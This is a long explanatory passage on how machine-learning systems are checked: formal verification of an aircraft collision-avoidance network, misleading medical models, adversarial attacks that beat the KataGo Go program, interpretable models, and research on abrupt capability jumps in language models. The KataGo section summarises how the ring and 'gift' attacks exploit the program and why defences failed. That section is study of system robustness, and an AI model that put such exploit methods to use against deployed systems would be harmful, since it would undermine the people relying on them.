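Collision avoidance between aircraft cannot rely on outcomes in this way, because collisions are too rare and too disastrous to learn from. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried mathematical proof instead, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was awkward for certified aircraft hardware. They were exploring a replacement made of 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network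 takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters but left inputs between them untested. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, covers those inputs too by searching for any input that breaks a stated rule. One rule is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and on a collision course.

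The search relies on each of the network's 300 hidden units computing max(0, *x*), which passes a positive number on unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. Fixing which of the two cases applies to each unit reduces the network to linear equations, and a standard method can then determine whether they allow a violation. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting with the cases undecided. It lets units temporarily depart from max(0, *x*), corrects them step by step, and splits the problem into two cases only when a unit keeps needing correction. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough. If the search ends without finding a violation, the rule being checked holds for every input in the stated range.

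Reluplex showed that two rules about aircraft directly ahead held in all 42 networks to which they applied, taking about eight hours of computing for one rule and three and a half for the other. It showed that a rule about distant, slower aircraft held in 41 networks, but it ran out of time on four more. It also found a fault in one network. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or give the all-clear, but for some inputs it did neither. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

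All this happened without anyone knowing what any hidden unit represents. The proof covers a whole region of the input space *X*, not only a test set *D*. The proof was possible because *X* has only five dimensions, each a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter with a few inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities over a million pixels that pick out pneumonia. For images, the rules people can state are mostly weaker, such as that tiny changes to the pixels should not change the answer.

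Network size is another obstacle to verification, because each extra unit can double the number of cases to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on the approach. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image analysis, but even with a better solver, someone must still specify the rule to check.

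The proofs also have gaps. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex cannot fully guarantee its results because it calculates with rounded numbers. They also left for later work whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

### Asthma as a sign of safety

Outcomes can mislead when the people who use a system's predictions also influence them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, logistic regression scored 0.77, and the best neural network scored 0.86.

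The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had found that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

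Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, with a model that is both flexible and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each fact, plus terms for selected pairs of facts:

*y* = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *y* is the predicted risk on a logarithmic scale, and a doctor can look at a graph of every term. With 56 terms, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. The asthma effect appeared again, as a graph that anyone could inspect. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out other oddities in the same model. Risk jumps at age 86, perhaps because doctors treat patients of that age less aggressively, and drops after 100, perhaps because they treat those patients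 more aggressively. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw a curve. Developers can also add the missing information, such as whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient.

More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. A model that followed the misleading pattern more closely would have scored better. The hospital needed to know who would die without the existing treatment, but the score was based on who died while receiving it. This is an example of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness.

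A readable model makes errors visible, but someone with the right knowledge still has to look for them. People caught this problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have missed a misleading curve for an obscure blood test.

### Two failures that outside data exposed

Doctors can't read a chest X-ray network in this way, so it has to be checked by other means. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on scans from one or two of these institutions, then tested them on new scans from the same places and from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the networks performed significantly worse on the outside scans.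 A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources but only 0.815 on Indiana's.

Part of the explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans, about 34% of which were positive, than in NIH's, where about 1% were. A rule that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai scan the higher score would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. A network trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right.

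A network can identify the hospital from a scan, but as with the probes described earlier, this does not prove that the pneumonia detector used that information. Zech and colleagues therefore varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training sources. A larger difference improved results on new scans from those sources but not on scans from Indiana, as expected if the detector was using the source to predict pneumonia. A hospital that tested the detector only on its own scans would have missed this problem.

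The Epic Sepsis Model also performed worse on outside data. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, offered the model to give each patient a regularly updated risk score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

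At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Alerts are most useful for patients whom clinicians have not treated with antibiotics in time, but only 7% of the sepsis patients were in this group and flagged by the model. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

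Part of the gap came from different definitions of success. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor probably also contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so using the order can make the model more accurate without giving the doctor new information.

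The original Epic model was a simple regression with fixed weights, like the credit-scoring model, and it was opaque to hospitals because the company kept it proprietary. A hospital that could read the list of predictors might have questioned the use of antibiotics as one of them. But even with the full set of weights, it would have needed local data to find that the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

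The second version of Epic's sepsis model is harder to interpret because it combines many decision trees. Hospitals can also train it further on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Complexity alone may not explain the improvement, because Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training.

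The new model still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis occurring within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

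### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that performance alone does not justify trust, even in Go, where every game has exact rules and a clear winner.

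Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go-playing system. The attacker could submit any board position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack worked almost every time, but only when KataGo looked few or no moves ahead. The researchers blocked it with a fixed rule about passing and repeated the training.

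In the second, more serious attack, the attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then gradually encloses the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before KataGo loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

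An adversary exposed this failure, which ordinary use had not revealed. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Such positions rarely arise when people try to play well or when a program plays against itself. A narrow task can still have a very large input space. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no test can cover them the way Reluplex covered regions of a five-number input.

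The weakness was difficult to fix. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional neural network, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

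| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on both attacks | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
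| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones when it could recapture only one, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents that recapture. The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, and each defended program learned to beat the attackers it had already met. But newly trained attackers could still beat every one of these programs, often using a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender. The convolutional design is an unlikely cause because the transformer was also beaten, and Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play.

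Wang, Gleave and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations differed greatly in a few channels of the 26th layer, and training on ring positions altered the same channels. The researchers had found something related to the fault, but only after they knew from the attacks what to look for, and the finding did not lead to a working repair.

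KataGo's lead over people in ordinary play also has limits. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was given a two-stone head start and beat it two games to one, according to Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours. The deciding game was a steady contest over territory, without the large captures that the ring attack produces.

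### Rudin's case for readable models

Drawing on cases such as the asthma rule, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An after-the-fact explanation is itself a simplified model of the opaque one, and if the two always agreed, nobody would need the original model. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

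Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data after careful preparation. Her theoretical reason is that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and the larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. An accurate readable model is therefore likely, but not guaranteed for any particular problem.

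Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its questionnaire has 137 items. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with much simpler models on records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A linear model with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Rudin describes a similarly accurate model that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

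Secrecy also made it harder to establish whether COMPAS was fair. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with their own model and concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the approximation handled age wrongly, and that COMPAS might not depend on race except through its correlation with those two factors. If the formula had been public, both sides could have checked it directly, and a defendant could have checked whether a clerk had entered the wrong number of convictions.

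The COMPAS comparison is strong evidence that this tool gained nothing from its secrecy or its long questionnaire, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. All the models were wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that no method could predict future arrests much better from the available facts. Simple models easily match complex ones when the data contain little predictive information. The pneumonia data support Rudin's argument better, because there the readable model matched its rivals at a high level of accuracy.

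Neither result carries over directly to images. Weld and Bansal, describing Caruana and colleagues' findings, limit the claim of equal accuracy to problems with a moderate number of meaningful features. A pixel is not meaningful in this sense, because its brightness can help indicate pneumonia only in combination with thousands of other pixels. Even an exact formula over pixels would therefore fail Lipton's test.

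Rudin answers that image models can be readable in another way, and points to networks that compare parts of a picture with training examples. A user can see, for instance, that the network classified a bird by matching its head to the head of a known species. On bird photographs, these networks were nearly as accurate as opaque ones. Such a design might have helped with the hospital X-rays, since a match between two metal tokens would have looked suspicious. But the user still cannot see why the network treats two image parts as similar.

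Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she would require developers to report how well readable models do on the same task. Either version would put pressure on a lender that wants to replace its regression with an opaque model. For an X-ray classifier, the rule would matter only if someone built an equally accurate readable model. It would matter even less for language models, because no short formula can write a discharge summary, let alone carry out a general agent's open-ended tasks.

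## Scaling studies and training experiments on abrupt changes in ability

No short formula can do a language model's work, so developers judge these models mainly by testing them. They also hope that tests of one model will indicate what a larger successor can do, which works if abilities grow gradually. But a model's complete failure at a task offers little reassurance if a somewhat larger model can do it well. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason for safety researchers to study abrupt changes, since tests of a half-trained model offer only limited assurance about the finished one. Evidence about abrupt changes comes from comparisons between models of different sizes and from experiments that follow training step by step.

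### Abilities that appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started the debate in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected test results for several families of language models, each covering a range of sizes. They called an ability emergent if the smaller models lack it and the larger ones have it. The score for such an ability stays near chance over a wide range of training computation, then climbs well above chance. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

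| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

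These models are old and their successors can do the tasks easily, but the table still shows that there is no single size at which language models become capable. The largest figure in the last column is about 28,000 times the smallest. Wei and colleagues add that better training data can lower the threshold for a given ability.

Even informed people can badly misjudge the scale at which an ability appears, as happened with Word in Context, a test of word meanings. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training computation.

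Some techniques also start to work only once models reach a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only once models were trained with about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved it in much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from fine-tuning smaller models of a different design.

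### How scoring can create a jump

The reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gets each one right with probability *q*. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

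*q*^*L*

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives the following scores.

| Accuracy per token | Answers wholly right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but the curves that assume independence still resemble the published ones.

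Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. Small test sets had also made the jumps look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 would get about one 20-token answer in 1,250 right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. When they used more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

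The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by using a harsh enough scoring rule.

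This is strong evidence that a finer measure would have given warning of many jumps, but the jumps still matter. If a discharge summary lists 20 doses, the patient needs all of them to be right, and raising the accuracy per dose from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of summaries without a wrong dose from 12% to 82%. A harmful task with 20 essential steps would become feasible just as quickly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks abrupt only under all-or-nothing scoring, but the answer matters less to a developer than whether anyone was tracking the finer measure.

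Tracking a continuous measure of performance may not be enough to predict an abrupt change in ability. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, models' loss, a continuous measure of how poorly they predict the correct answer, improved with scale while their scores stayed flat. They could not use this improvement to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a similar exam called C-Eval to test models at intermediate points in training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only after the overall training loss had dropped below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024)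 describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, a limit that no choice of metric can remove. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that which ones reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms remains an open question.

### Predictable totals, unpredictable tasks

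Developers who want to forecast a larger model's abilities often work in two steps. They predict its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then convert the loss into a score on a particular task. Loss is the more predictable of the two. A common formula for a model with *p* parameters and *d* tokens of training data is

*loss* = *E* + *A* / *p*^*α* + *B* / *d*^*β*

where *E* is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that such a law holds even for models with 4 million parameters, provided that researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. With 4 combinations of settings per size, no law was visible. With 256, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters was accurate for one of 268 million.

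Predicting task scores from loss is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 (39%). On the other 28 (61%), scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to fit a curve, or jumped. These 28 tasks are therefore not all examples of emergent abilities.

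The same task can also scale differently in different experimental set-ups. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's results but improved steadily in another's, although both teams had trained models on the same collection of web text. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another case, a trend was hidden only because the models had such similar losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho drew on only two earlier projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts routine. Until then, a developer who relies on a forecast for one task needs evidence that the task scales predictably in the developer's own set-up.

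Overall AI capability can rise smoothly even when performance on single tasks jumps. An index of AI capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an index averages 1,000 tasks, each of which goes from complete failure to complete success at its own threshold of training computation. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 10,000-fold range, each doubling of computation brings about 75 tasks from failure to success and raises the index by about 7.5 points out of 100. The index rises steadily, but nobody can tell from it which tasks will change next.

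Pretraining loss may be smooth for a similar reason. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns separate skills abruptly, but at different times because some are much more common in the data than others. One skill large enough to study is in-context learning, the use of information from earlier in the prompt. Researchers measured it by comparing how well models predict the 500th token of a text and the 50th. The difference changed sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports something similar, though only in one tiny model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The model's output changed from fragments to recognisable words at a distinct point that the loss curve did not reveal.

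### Same size, different luck

Neural networks begin training with random weights, and a number called a seed determines which ones. Large training runs are so expensive that researchers usually train one model at each size. A graph of ability against size can therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful models rose more gradually. On a related counting task, the researchers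 could get either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same training procedure by choosing different seeds.

All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split, which remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. There was also a real minimum size, since successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when they made the networks deeper. But successful runs were the majority only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would have put the minimum too high.

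This weakens the argument that an ability is still some way off because a smaller model lacked it. If 30% of training runs at a given size produce an ability, a developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of seeing no sign of it. Ten runs would reduce that chance to about 3%, but developers don't train ten copies of a leading model to check.

Repeating the experiment on full language models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, these models split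 into two groups, one still near zero and the other at 25% (the score for guessing among four options) or higher. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly 25% or higher on the 10% mixture.

So many of these models suddenly acquired the habit of answering with a valid option, and at most recovered some knowledge as well. This suggests that jumps on MMLU in general may partly reflect a new ability to take the test, since a model may know a good deal of history or law before it can show this on the exam.

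The last experiment by Zhao and colleagues concerns English grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. In "The unicorn that can sing does move", the speaker still moves "does", because it is the main clause's auxiliary. A rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence would wrongly move "can". The question examples used in training fitted both this word-order rule and the correct one. They tested models trained from 80 random seeds on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

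Questions like those in training could not have distinguished the two kinds of model. Inspecting the models might have, but a few sentences like the one about the unicorn that can sing would also have done it, with very little effort. The hard part is suspecting that there are two possible rules. Linguists had worked that out long ago for English grammar, but nobody has done the same for most of what a language model learns.

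Seed effects also complicate the link between loss and ability. Across 80 seeds, pretraining loss formed one smooth cluster even though task results split into two. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities, even where those abilities are hard to predict. Both could be right if the rule holds for most tasks but fails near a threshold, where small differences decide whether a model learns a skill. Barez and colleagues cite work in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. The size of seed effects in models as large as those now in use is unknown.

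### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the event inside the model that produces these jumps. They studied saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout the training of the Pythia language models. They covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each using a different random seed.

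The tasks were simple. In one, the prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then starts the list again, and the model has to supply the final 9. Others involved continuing a numbered list, completing a word that had appeared earlier, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. All ten models solved the copying task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some seeds succeeded and others never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

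Baherwani and colleagues propose that the jump comes from a change in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and draws information mostly from those with high weights. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy. Together, these two heads are enough to continue a repeated list.

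To test whether this change caused the jump, the researchers compared the checkpoints just before and after the jump. They ran a prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier model, forced one head at a time to use its recorded pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads at once recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier model evidently already had nearly everything else it needed.

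The test is somewhat biased toward success, because the researchers chose those 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they were testing. But the heads were not arbitrary, since different prompts for the copying task shared about 23% of their influential heads, compared with about 5% if the heads had been random. Barez and colleagues recount that another group intervened directly on the formation of such patterns. It changed the design of one-layer models so that a copying mechanism could form within a single layer, and the models then acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop.

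Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern in advance. In one, a network reads 16 binary digits and has to compute each new digit from three of them. Its loss fell in steps, and the step they examined came when two heads together found the right positions for one output. When the researchers nudged the network towards the correct positions from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once. With 32 digits instead of 16, the network could not learn most versions of the task in 10,000 training steps. Learning apparently takes so long because the network has to search for the right positions in a long text, and the researchers suspect that each head searches separately. That would explain why larger models, which have more heads, succeed earlier and more often.

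Baherwani and colleagues' account is convincing for simple abilities in small models, and they claim no more than that. All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, and each task requires a single correct token. Planning a cyberattack or repairing software over several hours presumably requires many skills at once, and those skills might develop together or one by one. Barez and colleagues describe other controlled experiments in which heads developed gradually and only their combined effect changed sharply.

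### Could inspection give a warning?

If a model's internals change before its behaviour jumps, someone monitoring them might be able to predict the jump. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this most clearly in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs remained low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed, sudden generalisation grokking.

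Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, much as hours are positions on a clock, and adds numbers by combining rotations. For each possible answer *c*, it then computes

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

which is largest when *c* is the right answer. A single wave of this kind also comes close to its peak at some wrong answers, so the network adds up waves for five values of *k*, and these reinforce one another only at the right one. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

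They could then measure how far each part of the network had developed throughout training. One measure was the network's error with only the five frequencies left in, which tracks the general method. Another was its error on the training pairs with those frequencies taken out, which tracks memorisation. Both changed continuously before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The general method had been forming for a long time alongside the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped once training had begun to remove them. An evaluator who watched only the test score would have seen no change for thousands of passes.

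This is limited as a warning system because the researchers read the five frequencies off the finished network, so they knew what to look for only after the ability had appeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that measures made this way may not carry over to other tasks. A language model also has no single method to decode and no table of all possible inputs.

Barez and colleagues list further cases in which an internal change preceded a change in ability. In one kind of language model, attention to grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In another study, the mechanism for recalling facts took shape while factual accuracy was still flat. But they caution that nearly all this evidence is retrospective, because researchers identified the mechanism after training and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. They want researchers to make predictions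 in advance before anyone relies on such signals.

Retrospective studies also start from an ability that did appear, so they don't show how often a similar internal change occurs without a new ability following. A developer would need to know that before halting an expensive training run because of such a change.

Some forecasting methods don't use a model's internals. Barez and colleagues report a method in which researchers fine-tune small models on the task of interest, which makes the ability appear at a lower general level of capability. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers can estimate when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. The method has predicted whether an ability would be present in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is useful but limited, since PaLM used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Other researchers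 forecast which passages a large model will memorise by examining smaller or partly trained models. Internal warning signs will have to predict better than these methods, or at least add to them, to be worth using in decisions about training.

### A narrow system that learned abruptly

Narrow systems can also change abruptly during training. The network that groks can only add, and AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself, went through a period of rapid change. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) combines probes of the network at different stages of training with an analysis of its games. Many human chess concepts became readable from the network's activations. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary, this happened mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and AlphaZero rediscovered much of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

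Hardly anyone would see a sudden improvement in AlphaZero's play as a reason to keep it away from users. Its developers wanted it to become good at chess, and they could measure its strength at any time by having it play. A general-purpose model might improve just as suddenly at writing malicious code while its developers are watching its translation scores. Sudden changes are worrying in general-purpose models because these models have more abilities that can change without anyone measuring them.

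AlphaZero also shows a limit of using probes as a warning device. Researchers could probe for king safety or an advantage in pieces because chess players already had names for these ideas. Someone has to think of an ability before they can train a probe for it, just as they do before they can write a test for it.

### Testing the finished model

An abrupt change in ability makes it hard to predict what the next model will do, but testing can still show what it can do once it is trained. Anyone who had given PaLM the Word in Context test would have seen that it could pass. For release decisions, the main lesson of these studies is to test every new model from scratch, whatever its predecessor's results.

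Evaluators also need to test the version that people will use. Companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how performance collapses abruptly when this compression passes a certain point, and how larger models can be compressed further before this happens. A hospital that tests the full model and then installs a compressed one might therefore get more wrong doses than it expects.

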